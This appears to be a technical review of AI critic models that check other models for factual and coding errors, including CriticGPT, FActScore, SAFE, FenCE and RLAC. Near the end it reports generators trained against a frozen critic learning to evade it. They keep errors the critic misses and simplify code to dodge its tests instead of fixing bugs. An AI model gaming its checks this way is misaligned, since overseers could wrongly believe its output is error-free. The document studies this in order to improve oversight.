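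Human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code, which CriticGPT couldn't. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. People had already caught all of these bugs, so the test doesn't show how well CriticGPT catches errors that people overlook.

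CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than the human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues describe the rate as still quite high. People who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone and wrote more complete reviews than people without help.

Finding more bugs went together with inventing more. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

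reward-model score + m · number of quoted passages

A larger m favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would be best for training a model. When errors are rare, a small m gives better precision, but a careful human editor can tolerate the extra false reports that come with a larger one.

Some of these findings should carry over to factual errors. Planting errors gives raters a known error to look for, and a critic that writes longer lists of objections to a biography will also tend to catch more errors and make more mistakes. The high detection rates are less likely to carry over. One of CriticGPT's objections was that a program checked whether a file was in a safe folder by looking only at the start of its path. Any expert can see that flaw in the code itself, but spotting a wrong birth year in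 a biography takes outside knowledge. The closest parallel in code review is remembering how a particular software library behaves, which some of the human reviewers did not know.

In one experiment, researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve programming. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers looked at "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The critic was evidently good at picking out answers worth another look. But the 24% does not measure how often it found factual errors, and a persuasive critique may have led some people to lower a rating without good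 reason.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on harder material, pairing a correct and an incorrect solution to difficult competition problems and asking people to choose the correct one without running the code. Giving people one critique of each solution did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find correct ones, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to match that sampling.

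### Current models as fact checkers

Newer models have learned more facts, but tests of them as closed-book critics often report only accuracy. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) asked two small Gemini models whether the scientific literature supported, contradicted or did not settle each of 100 biomedical claims. From memory, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified 55% correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 59%.

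Both models did much worse than these averages on claims that the evidence didn't settle. According to the labels, the evidence settled 64 of the claims, and the reported figures imply that each model classified 53 of these (83%) correctly. For the other 36, the correct answer was "not enough information", which one model gave for 2 claims and the other for 6. Some of these mistakes may be harmless, because the labels refer to particular abstracts and another paper may have settled the claim. Still, a critic that almost never gives this answer will judge many claims without enough information.

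The models' own references don't protect against factual errors. Without search, the models cited 335 ID numbers from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and 327 of these belonged to real papers. A second language model judged only 3 of the 327 relevant to the claim. One paper cited for a claim about immune signaling was about eyeglasses for children.

Critics with the same accuracy can differ in how many errors they miss and how many false alarms they raise. Suppose two critics each score 83% on a set in which half of the claims are false. The first could catch 66% of the false claims and flag no true ones, while the second catches every false claim but also flags 34% of the true ones. In a text with 50 false claims out of 1,000, the first would flag 33 claims, all of them false. The second would flag 373, of which 50 would be false, for a precision of 13%.

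Accuracy is even harder to interpret when models can decline to give a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) had five older models classify 61,514 claims as true or false, or give no verdict. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy at 73%, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so its accuracy can only refer to the rest. Over all the claims, GPT-4o was right on about 42% and wrong on 15%, while GPT-3.5 was right on about 58% and wrong on 25%. Which model is the better critic depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

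A model can sometimes check a claim more accurately from memory than with poor search results. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a frontier model scored higher when given only the claim than when also given documents retrieved by a search. The model's training data probably includes some claims from public test sets along with their verdicts, which would make its memory look more reliable than it would on new claims.

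Sensitivity also depends on whether the prompt asks for a check. *Pushback in a Haystack* tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on the statement or a professor asked for related papers. Most models objected less often to these requests than to the direct question. About 65% of the responses to the requests contained an objection, and 29% of them mixed objections with agreement or praise. Objections were rarer when the prompt attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

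A critic inside a larger system is usually told directly to check for errors, so the results for casual requests understate what it could do. The mixed responses still make it hard to count how many errors a critic flags. In an experiment with 300 people, the same researchers found that ambiguous objections may fail to correct a reader's false belief. A program that searches for the word "incorrect" could also miss these objections.

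### When the critic makes the same mistake

Using a different model as the critic may catch mistakes that the actor misses, but how well this works depends on how often the two models are wrong in the same way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

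On a set of 14,042 questions with answers from 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

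Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even people who had learned separately would choose the same ones more often than random guessers would. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Errors shared for the first reason still matter to anyone who relies on a critic, because a critic that favors the same wrong option as the actor will miss the error.

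Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers in place of the answer key to grade the others. The grader passes a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader also gets half of the actor's failed questions wrong. If their wrong answers to those questions matched one time in three, the rate expected by chance, the grader would pass 17% of the actor's errors. If they matched 60% of the time, it would pass 30%. As expected, the graders in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

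This apparent favoritism towards related models follows from comparing answers and doesn't require the grader to recognize or prefer anyone's writing. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), among others, have studied self-preference, in which a model rates its own text too highly. The joint version of Chain-of-Verification shows another source of leniency, because a model with its draft in its context tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. Hiding the draft helps with this repetition but doesn't correct a false belief that the model would state anyway.

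Shared beliefs can undo a good test result. Suppose a critic catches 80 of 100 false claims in a test with randomly planted errors, and so misses 20. Now give it 100 false claims that an actor has written, half of which rest on a belief that the critic shares and never flags. It misses all 50 of those. It also misses 20% of the other 50, which is 10 more, so it misses 60 in total and its sensitivity is 40%. In general, if q is the share of errors that rest on shared beliefs and s is the sensitivity on the rest, the overall sensitivity is

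(1 − q) · s

With s = 0.8, every 10 additional claims that rest on a shared belief add 8 misses. In the earlier example, with 50 false claims out of 1,000 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the critic would catch 20 errors instead of 40, and its precision would also fall from 30% to 17%.

Most of the errors that remain after such a check are shared, 50 out of 60 in this case, so adding another critic with the same beliefs helps little. If the second critic catches 80% of the 10 other errors, the number missed falls only from 60 to 52. Without shared beliefs, the first critic would have missed 20 errors and the second would have cut that to 4. Catching the 50 shared errors requires a critic that has learned something different or can look the claims up.

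## Tests of critics that can consult sources

A critic that shares the actor's false beliefs can still catch the resulting errors if it compares the text with a document rather than with its own memory. Most critics of this kind work in four steps:

1. Split the text into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. Find passages that bear on each claim, in an encyclopedia or through a search engine.
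3. Judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.
4. Combine the judgments into a score or verdict for the whole text.

The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1876, won two Nobel Prizes" makes three claims. A good encyclopedia article supports the birthplace and the prizes but contradicts the year, so the critic can object to the year alone. The critic can fail at any step. It may drop the year when it splits the sentence into claims, retrieve a passage about Curie's daughter, or misread the right passage.

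### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used these steps to measure how factual a language model's biographies are. For a text y,

f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it writes, leaving out refusals. The source was English Wikipedia. The researchers deliberately asked whether a trusted source supports a fact, rather than whether the fact is true, so the score counts unsupported claims. It measures factual errors only as far as Wikipedia is correct and complete. The definition also assumes that support is never debatable, that the source never contradicts itself and that every fact matters equally, so a wrong birth year costs no more than a wrong middle name.

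To get reference labels, the researchers hired freelance fact-checkers to judge biographies of 183 people. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web. When two people labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the model. Most disagreements were over debatable cases, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" if he produced one music video.

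In the automatic version, one language model splits the text into facts, a retrieval system picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a second model labels each fact true or false. Min and colleagues also ran the second model without the passages, as a closed-book critic. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsupported facts, with ChatGPT as the critic.

| Writer of the biographies | Flagging every fact | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
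|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 71.4 | 40.0 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 25.4 | 80.2 |
| PerplexityAI | 30.9 | 25.4 | 65.8 |

When ChatGPT checked facts from memory, it did worse than a critic that flags everything, mainly because it flagged so little. It passed about 90% of the facts in its own biographies, although Wikipedia supported only 58%. Giving it passages to consult more than doubled its score on every writer's biographies. However, the passages came from the right person's page, so the test left out much of the difficulty of searching.

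For ChatGPT's biographies, the F1 score and the share of facts the critic passed imply that, when given passages, it caught roughly three quarters of the unsupported facts and wrongly flagged about 7% of the supported ones. At those rates, in a text with 50 unsupported claims out of 1,000, the critic would make about 37 correct flags and 67 mistaken ones. When errors are this rare, most of its flags would be mistaken even with access to the right article.

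The paper's best-known result, an error below 2%, is the difference between the automatic and human scores for all of a model's biographies together, using whichever version of the critic suited that model best. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in this total. For ChatGPT's biographies, labeling facts at random would come within 8.3 points of the correct score. A critic built on a small LLaMA model was off by 0.4 points and one built on ChatGPT by 6.8, even though the LLaMA critic was worse at judging individual facts. A low error on the total makes a method suitable for ranking actors, but it is weak evidence that the method can find the false sentence in a biography.

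### SAFE and later corrections

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, checks that it is relevant to the question, writes Google queries and reasons about the results. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. SAFE's labels matched those of the FActScore annotators for 72% of about 16,000 facts. When Wei and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements themselves, they sided with SAFE in 76. Even if every label SAFE and the annotators agreed on was right, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the annotators, who had to rely on Wikipedia while SAFE could use the whole web.

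The choice of source affects how many claims a critic marks as unsupported more than how many it marks as supported. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced the Google search in SAFE with a Wikipedia search and compared the two sets of results. The correlation between the counts was 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

FActScore also ignores length. A biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a measure of recall. If a text has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, and readers want about K facts, then

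precision = S / (S + N), recall = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 100, the one-line biography has a recall of 1% and an F1 of about 2%.

Later work mostly corrects how these methods split and select claims. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that FActScore produces many incomplete facts because it splits one sentence at a time. For example, nobody can check "She won it again in 1911" without knowing who "she" is and what she won. SAFE's rewriting step addresses this, but Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that its relevance check discards many verifiable claims, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recounts. The critic never judges these claims, even if they are false. Their replacement, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and suggestions.

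The other main concern is the amount of work that checking takes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) notes that a long answer can contain hundreds of facts, and SAFE puts each one through five steps. The paper's own method, BAFE, uses Google only for facts that a first check leaves unsupported. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is confident. The risk is that an error the model shares with the actor passes without a search.

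### The same critic with and without a search engine

FActScore's comparison is about detecting errors. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether sources also help a model correct its answers. The model writes an answer, searches Google, critiques the answer using the results and revises it, for up to three rounds. The search tool was crude, returning at most 400 characters from the top page. In the version without tools, the model follows the same prompts but supplies the evidence from memory.

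The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the answer key on 500 questions from each test. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that allows for ambiguous questions. In ReAct, the model searches while it writes its first answer, with no review.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, from memory | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Review from memory | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
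| Review with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| ReAct | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| Review with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

Reviewing from memory brought small gains at best, and with two other models, text-davinci-003 and LLaMA-2-70B, it lowered the score on two of the three tests. Some of the gains from reviewing with search, such as the 2.2 points on TriviaQA, are small enough to be chance, but search raised every score with both of these models.

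Kamoi and colleagues objected to comparisons in which only the reviewer can search. The ReAct row helps to address this objection because ReAct searches too. On HotpotQA, searching from the start did almost as well as reviewing with search, so access to Google explains most of the gain there. On the other two tests, reviewing with search did much better than ReAct. One plausible reason is that a draft gives the critic something specific to look up. But on TriviaQA, ReAct did worse than even the first answer, so searching from the start may instead have led the model to miss questions it could have answered without searching.

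The last row shows scores when the answer key is used to leave correct answers unchanged. These scores are 4 to 8 points higher than those from ordinary review with search, and much of that difference comes from correct answers that became wrong after the critic's review.

Gou and colleagues also measured detection directly by having ChatGPT rate the correctness of its own answers. With search, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.83 on the three tests, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 when the model rated its answers from memory. Sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed with the original came close without using any sources, with AUCs of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.83, and equaled the critic with search on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, the critic classified 88.2% of answers correctly, but marking every answer correct would have scored 86.4%.

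The researchers then read a sample of HotpotQA answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong. Before the critic's review, 36% of these contained false facts, misread evidence or inconsistencies. After it, 7% did, although 10% were correct first answers that the critic had made wrong. Of the "errors" that remained after the review, 49% were not errors, because the answer key was ambiguous, wrong or out of date. Automatic scoring can therefore seriously underestimate a critic with access to current sources.

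### FenCE, a critic trained to judge evidence

The critics described so far are general models following a prompt. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained a critic, FenCE, to check claims for factual errors. It reads a claim and some documents, writes a short critique, and labels the claim supported, contradictory or unverified.

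FenCE's training data started from public datasets in which people had judged claims made by language models in summaries, answers and dialogues. Most of these datasets contain only labels, so the researchers had Llama3-70B-chat write up to ten critiques for each example, each ending in a verdict. They kept a critique whose verdict matched the human label and discarded the example if none did. To help FenCE handle sources other than news articles and Wikipedia, they also collected further documents for each claim from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, and kept them if Llama's verdict on the claim still matched the original label. A manual check found that 43 of 45 critiques and 44 of 45 sets of documents were accurate.

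The second filter also removes cases in which a claim is unsupported by one source and true according to another. Suppose a summary includes Curie's correct birth year, which the original article leaves out. The human label is "not supported", but a Bing search returns plenty of support, so the verdicts conflict and the filter drops the new documents. FenCE's training data therefore contains few examples of this distinction, which matters a great deal for factual errors.

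Xie and colleagues tested FenCE on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people judged claims against documents. The training raised the balanced accuracy of the underlying 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 66.4% to 74.7%. Training on the original labels alone gave 71.8%, and adding only the critiques to those labels gave 73.7%. FenCE matched MiniCheck, a small dedicated classifier, and came close to GPT-4, which scored 75.3%. FenCE's balanced accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 60.3% to 88.6%.

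These figures measure an easier task than open-ended fact-checking, because the benchmark supplies the document and the critic doesn't have to find it. If FenCE was equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, then in a text with 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, it would catch 37 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 240 supported ones. This means only 13% of its flags would be right.

A critic this imprecise can still help train an actor. The generator wrote five biographies for each of 400 people, and FenCE judged their claims. When FenCE flagged a claim, the generator corrected it using the critique, or removed it if the generator could not determine whether it was true. FenCE then scored all the versions, and the generator was trained to prefer those with a higher share of supported claims.

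After training, Llama3-8B-chat's average biography of 100 other people went from 17.8 correct facts and 17.2 errors to 20.4 correct facts and 10.8 errors. The share of correct facts rose from 51.0% to 65.4%, while the best competing method reached 58.5%. Better detection accounts for only part of this improvement. When Xie and colleagues replaced an untrained evaluator with FenCE in three existing training methods, the share rose by only 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points. The rest of the advantage came from combining revision with scoring. The trained generator also wrote less about obscure people and declined more often to write about them, so it partly learned which subjects to avoid. The final evaluation used the same three search tools as the training, so it could miss errors that those tools systematically fail to reveal.

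*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) applies the claim-by-claim method to summaries of documents that the critic already has. A model estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, and the method multiplies these to get a probability for the whole summary. The product falls quickly with length, so ten claims at 95% each give 60%. On HaluEval, the method classified 76.2% of summaries correctly with GPT-4, barely more than the 75.5% from a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With ChatGPT, the method scored 71.2% and the single prompt 61.2%. The researchers also inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's judgments on summaries of scientific abstracts. They agreed with GPT-4 on every claim it had passed, but with only 66% of its objections. Many of the real errors were subtle, such as citing two papers for a finding that only one of them supports.

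### Checking each word as the actor writes

All of these critics check a finished text or at least a finished passage. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, instead check the text while the model is writing it. They studied models that turn structured data, such as the entry (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867), into sentences. Their "text critic" is a classifier that reads the data and the text so far and returns the probability that the two match.

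Let x be the data, y₍ᵢ₎ the next token, y₍<ᵢ₎ the text before it and y₍≤ᵢ₎ the text including it. Let c stand for the event that the text matches the data. Bayes' rule gives

P(y₍ᵢ₎ | y₍<ᵢ₎, x, c) ∝ P(c | y₍≤ᵢ₎, x) · P(y₍ᵢ₎ | y₍<ᵢ₎, x)

The last factor is the language model's ordinary probability for the token, and the factor before it is the critic's. In practice, Lango and Dušek add the logarithms and multiply the critic's by a weight λ:

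score(y₍ᵢ₎) = λ · ln P(c | y₍≤ᵢ₎, x) + ln P(y₍ᵢ₎ | y₍<ᵢ₎, x)

This λ is unrelated to the one in advantage estimation. Suppose the language model gives 1876 a probability of 0.6 and 1867, the correct year, a probability of 0.3, while the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.95. At λ = 1, the products are 0.06 and 0.285, so the correct year scores higher. At λ = 0.25, which the researchers used in their main experiment, the critic's factors become 0.56 and 0.99. The products are then 0.34 and 0.30, so the wrong year scores higher despite its low probability from the critic.

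This critic and a value network both score every prefix, but the critic judges only whether the text so far fits the data, assuming the rest will go well. It also gets a label for every prefix. The correct examples are beginnings of reference texts, and the researchers made the incorrect ones automatically, in the simplest case by replacing the last token with a random one.

Five critics were trained on different kinds of artificial errors. They correctly classified 92% to 98% of held-out examples of the same kind, but their effect on the writing was more modest. Five language experts examined 100 outputs from each system on WebNLG, a standard data-to-text benchmark. Without a critic, 40 outputs contained a major unsupported statement. With three of the critics the number fell to 29 or 30, and with the other two only to 37. Those two were trained on errors proposed by the actor itself, some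 of which may have been acceptable alternatives that the automatic labeling counted as wrong. On a second dataset, made from dialogues, two critics improved the score on an automatic measure of agreement with the data and three lowered it.

The critic examines only the actor's five most probable tokens, so the method can't help when none of them is a good option. The method also needs the facts in advance. For an open-ended biography, the system would have to retrieve them before the actor wrote the sentence, when it was still unclear which fact would come next.

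### How evidence-based checking fails

Sometimes the search misses evidence that exists. In the CRITIC experiments, refusals for lack of evidence made up 12% of the HotpotQA answers marked wrong after the review, up from 2% before it. Better search is the obvious remedy. *SAGE* (2025) describes a critic for short answers that searches repeatedly, summarizes what it finds and refines its query. The paper reports that this is more reliable than a single search, particularly in ambiguous cases, but costs more. FaStFact gives the critic long stretches of a document instead of search snippets, which often leave out the decisive sentence.

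A claim can also be true but missing from the source. Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that ChatGPT had written and Wikipedia did not support, and searched the whole web for them. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir, which was in Google Books. These omissions hardly mattered because ChatGPT's biographies had so many real errors, but they matter more when the actor is better. For example, a critic might make no mistakes in comparing claims with its source, but use a source that omits 5% of true claims. If half of 1,000 claims are false, it flags those 500 and 25 true ones, for a precision of 95%. If only 50 are false, it flags those 50 and about 48 true ones, for a precision of 51%. A wider search helps because it reduces the share of true claims without support.

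A related mistake, this time in judgment, is to treat a claim as false because the source doesn't mention it. FActScore uses the same label for claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were errors that they could identify only by reading the whole page, often because something was missing from it. One was the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's page mentions. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity.

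The silence is much stronger evidence in the first case. Suppose 5% of claims are false, the source never supports a false claim, and it mentions a share m of the true ones. The probability that an unmentioned claim is false is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · (1 − m))

If a filmography lists 98% of an actor's films, this probability is 72%. If an encyclopedia article mentions 20% of a person's charitable gifts, it is about 6%, hardly more than before the search. Better search can raise m, but a source that doesn't mention a claim still doesn't contradict it. The critic needs a separate label for undecided claims, as FenCE has, and some idea of what the source would normally include. The label doesn't help if the system then counts "unverified" claims as errors, as Xie and colleagues did when they revised and scored biographies.

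The source may be wrong. The text of one Wikipedia page gave 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table on the same page gave 2008. Consulting several sources helps if they are independent, but websites often copy from each other. A search engine can therefore return the same mistake ten times, and more results would only make the critic more confident in it.

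Search doesn't help a critic that has the right passage but misjudges it. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a critic marked the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as supported, even though the Wikipedia passage describes him as a Canadian architect. The critic apparently relied on an association between his name and Nigeria rather than on the passage. Current models still misjudge passages, as the hard cases in *Is this Citation on Point?* showed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* gave an example in which retrieved documents made a critic less accurate.

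A critic also cannot trust the actor's citations instead of checking the claims. In the PerplexityAI biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

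## Training experiments that use a critic to make a generator more accurate

A critic with sources can also provide the reward in training, but checking every claim takes a lot of work. If a model learns from 1,200 biographies per round and each contains about 30 claims, every round takes about 36,000 checks. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by training a text critic to pick out the claims most likely to be false and checking only those.

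In RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the generator writes a biography, and the critic, a closed-book language model, picks out one claim in it. A validator then checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true, and the generator gets the reverse.

### From checking every claim to finding a false one

Let x be the request for a biography, y the text that the generator writes, and C(y) the set of claims in it. R(y, c) is 1 if claim c is true and 0 if it is false. The product of R(y, c) over all the claims is then 1 for a biography without errors and 0 for any other, and the aim is a generator that makes the average of this product as high as possible. Because every factor is 0 or 1, the product equals its smallest factor:

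∏ R(y, c) = min R(y, c), with c ranging over C(y)

A single false claim is therefore enough to settle the result, but someone has to find it. This is the critic's job. Write π for the generator's policy and κ for the critic's, which reads the biography and picks a claim. The average of R over the critic's picks can't be lower than the minimum, and a critic that picks a false claim whenever there is one reaches the minimum. The objective becomes

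max over π, min over κ: E[ R(y, c) ], where y comes from π(· | x) and c from κ(· | x, y)

The generator tries to raise this average and the critic tries to lower it.

The two objectives are equivalent only if the critic is perfect. Suppose the critic finds a false claim in a flawed biography with probability h. An error-free biography always gets a reward of 1, while a flawed one gets 1 − h on average, so avoiding the error raises the generator's average reward by only h. If one of 20 claims is false and the critic picks one at random, h is 0.05.

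Even if the critic picks claims at random, the reward still carries some information, because the average reward for a text is the share of its claims that are true, which is the text's FActScore. A better critic shifts the generator's training goal from a high share of true claims towards having no false ones.

### One biography, step by step

The prompt that Wu and colleagues gave the critic includes a sample biography of Albert Einstein in four sentences, the second of which gives his birthplace as New York City. If a generator had written it, training would go as follows:

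1. The critic, working from memory, explains that Einstein was born in Ulm, gives the sentence number, 2, and restates the false claim in at most eight words.
2. The validator checks that sentence 2 really makes this claim. Otherwise the critic could earn rewards by objecting to false claims that it had made up.
3. The fact-checking component of FActScore compares the claim with Wikipedia and finds it false.
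4. The critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0.

If the critic had objected to the sentence about relativity instead, the claim would have passed and the generator would have received a reward of 1 despite the wrong birthplace.

The sample's first sentence also contains a subtler mistake that is missing from the expected answer. It credits Einstein with discovering the photoelectric effect, which he explained but did not discover. The critic is prompted to find the most clearly verifiable error, so it has little reason to report a mistake like this until the generator stops making more obvious ones.

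For each person, the generator writes ten biographies. Those that pass become positive examples and those that fail become negative ones. The generator then learns by direct preference optimization, or DPO, which minimizes

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Here y⁺ is a biography that passed, y⁻ is one that failed, π₀ is a reference copy of the generator, and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable relative to y⁻. The critic learns the same way from four objections to each biography. Objections to a real error are the positive examples, and objections to a true claim, or to a claim the text doesn't make, are the negative ones.

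RLAC has no value network, and the validator's verdict doesn't identify which words the generator should change. DPO lowers the probability of the whole Einstein biography, including its correct sentences, relative to a better one. The critic gets much more precise feedback, because each reward depends on a fact check of a single claim.

### Results for fifty people

Wu and colleagues took 170 people from a dataset of Wikipedia biographies, trained on 120 and tested on the other 50. The generator and the critic started from the same Qwen3 model. For comparison, they trained generators with two other methods. FactTune-FS, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues published in 2024, uses FActScore to check every fact. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that scores a text without looking anything up.

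The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers asked for eight sentences per person.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC removed three quarters of the errors and slightly increased the number of correct facts. FactTune-FS, which checks every fact, achieved most of the same improvement. RLAC's biographies averaged 0.8 fewer errors than FactTune-FS's, but also 0.8 fewer correct facts. RLAC's FActScore was higher for both model sizes and both text lengths, by 0.010 to 0.042. All these comparisons use the same 50 people and have no confidence intervals, so chance may explain some of RLAC's lead.

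The reduction in checks is clearer. RLAC checks four objections to each of 1,200 biographies, which takes 4,800 checks per round and 76,800 over 16 rounds. Checking every fact takes more checks as the text gets longer, so FactTune-FS needed 4.4 times as many checks as RLAC for four-sentence texts and 5.7 times as many for eight-sentence texts. These counts leave out the computation needed to run and train the critic. Checking four randomly chosen claims per biography would also have taken 4,800 checks per round. Wu and colleagues did not include this comparison, so their results don't show how much accuracy the critic adds for the same number of checks.

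The generator's FActScore first fell from 0.653 to 0.641, which the researchers attribute to early objections from the critic that were trivial or wrong.

### Random verdicts and a frozen critic

Wu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts matter, using the 4-billion-parameter model and eight sentences. One version replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. Another kept the critic frozen while the generator learned.

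| Version | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

A generator trained with random verdicts did no better than an untrained one. This confirms that the reward has to depend on the facts. But it doesn't show what happens if a system has no validator and treats every objection as correct, because random verdicts also discard any information the critic provides.

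The frozen critic produced a slightly higher score, so the gain in FActScore did not depend on training the critic. Training the critic did preserve more content. The generator trained with the learning critic wrote 3.8 more correct facts per biography than the one trained with the frozen critic, and 1.1 more errors, so about 78% of the additional facts were correct. FActScore does not rise simply because a biography contains more correct facts. Under the F1@K measure described earlier, with K set to 25 facts, the averages in the table give about 0.84 for the trained critic and 0.76 for the frozen one.

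The researchers also tracked what share of the claims named by the critic were true. This share rose quickly to about 81% with the frozen critic and more slowly with the trained critic, reaching about 60% by round 16.

The trained critic was therefore right about 40% of the time, but that figure depends on more than its ability to detect errors. It had to name an error in every biography, even one without errors, and errors became scarcer as the generator improved. It is fairer to compare the critics with random picks. If these figures come from the same runs as the table, the frozen critic did no better than chance by the end, since 82.5% of the facts in its generator's test biographies were true. In the trained critic's run, about 18% of the facts were false, so the critic found a false one roughly twice as often as random picks would have. Both comparisons are rough because the critics'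 figures are from training and the shares of true facts are from the test.

A generator can come to evade a fixed critic without intending to deceive it. Training removes the errors that the critic recognizes, because only those reduce the generator's reward, and leaves the rest. The generator trained against the frozen critic still made nearly four errors per biography. A developer who saw the critic's objections fail more and more often could easily conclude that the text had become almost error-free.

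Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in programming, where the critic's task is to write a test that the generator's code will fail. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations of earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. In the end, the generator solved 93.3% of the HumanEval programming problems with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

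### The validator as examiner

FActScore supplied both the training rewards and the final test scores. The test covered new people, so the generator couldn't succeed by memorizing the right answers. But if FActScore regularly accepts some kind of false claim, training rewards that kind of claim and the test counts it as correct. This is a realistic concern because Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT missed roughly a quarter of the unsupported facts in its own biographies, even when given Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues report no human check of the finished biographies, so the true number of errors may be higher than 3.0 per biography.

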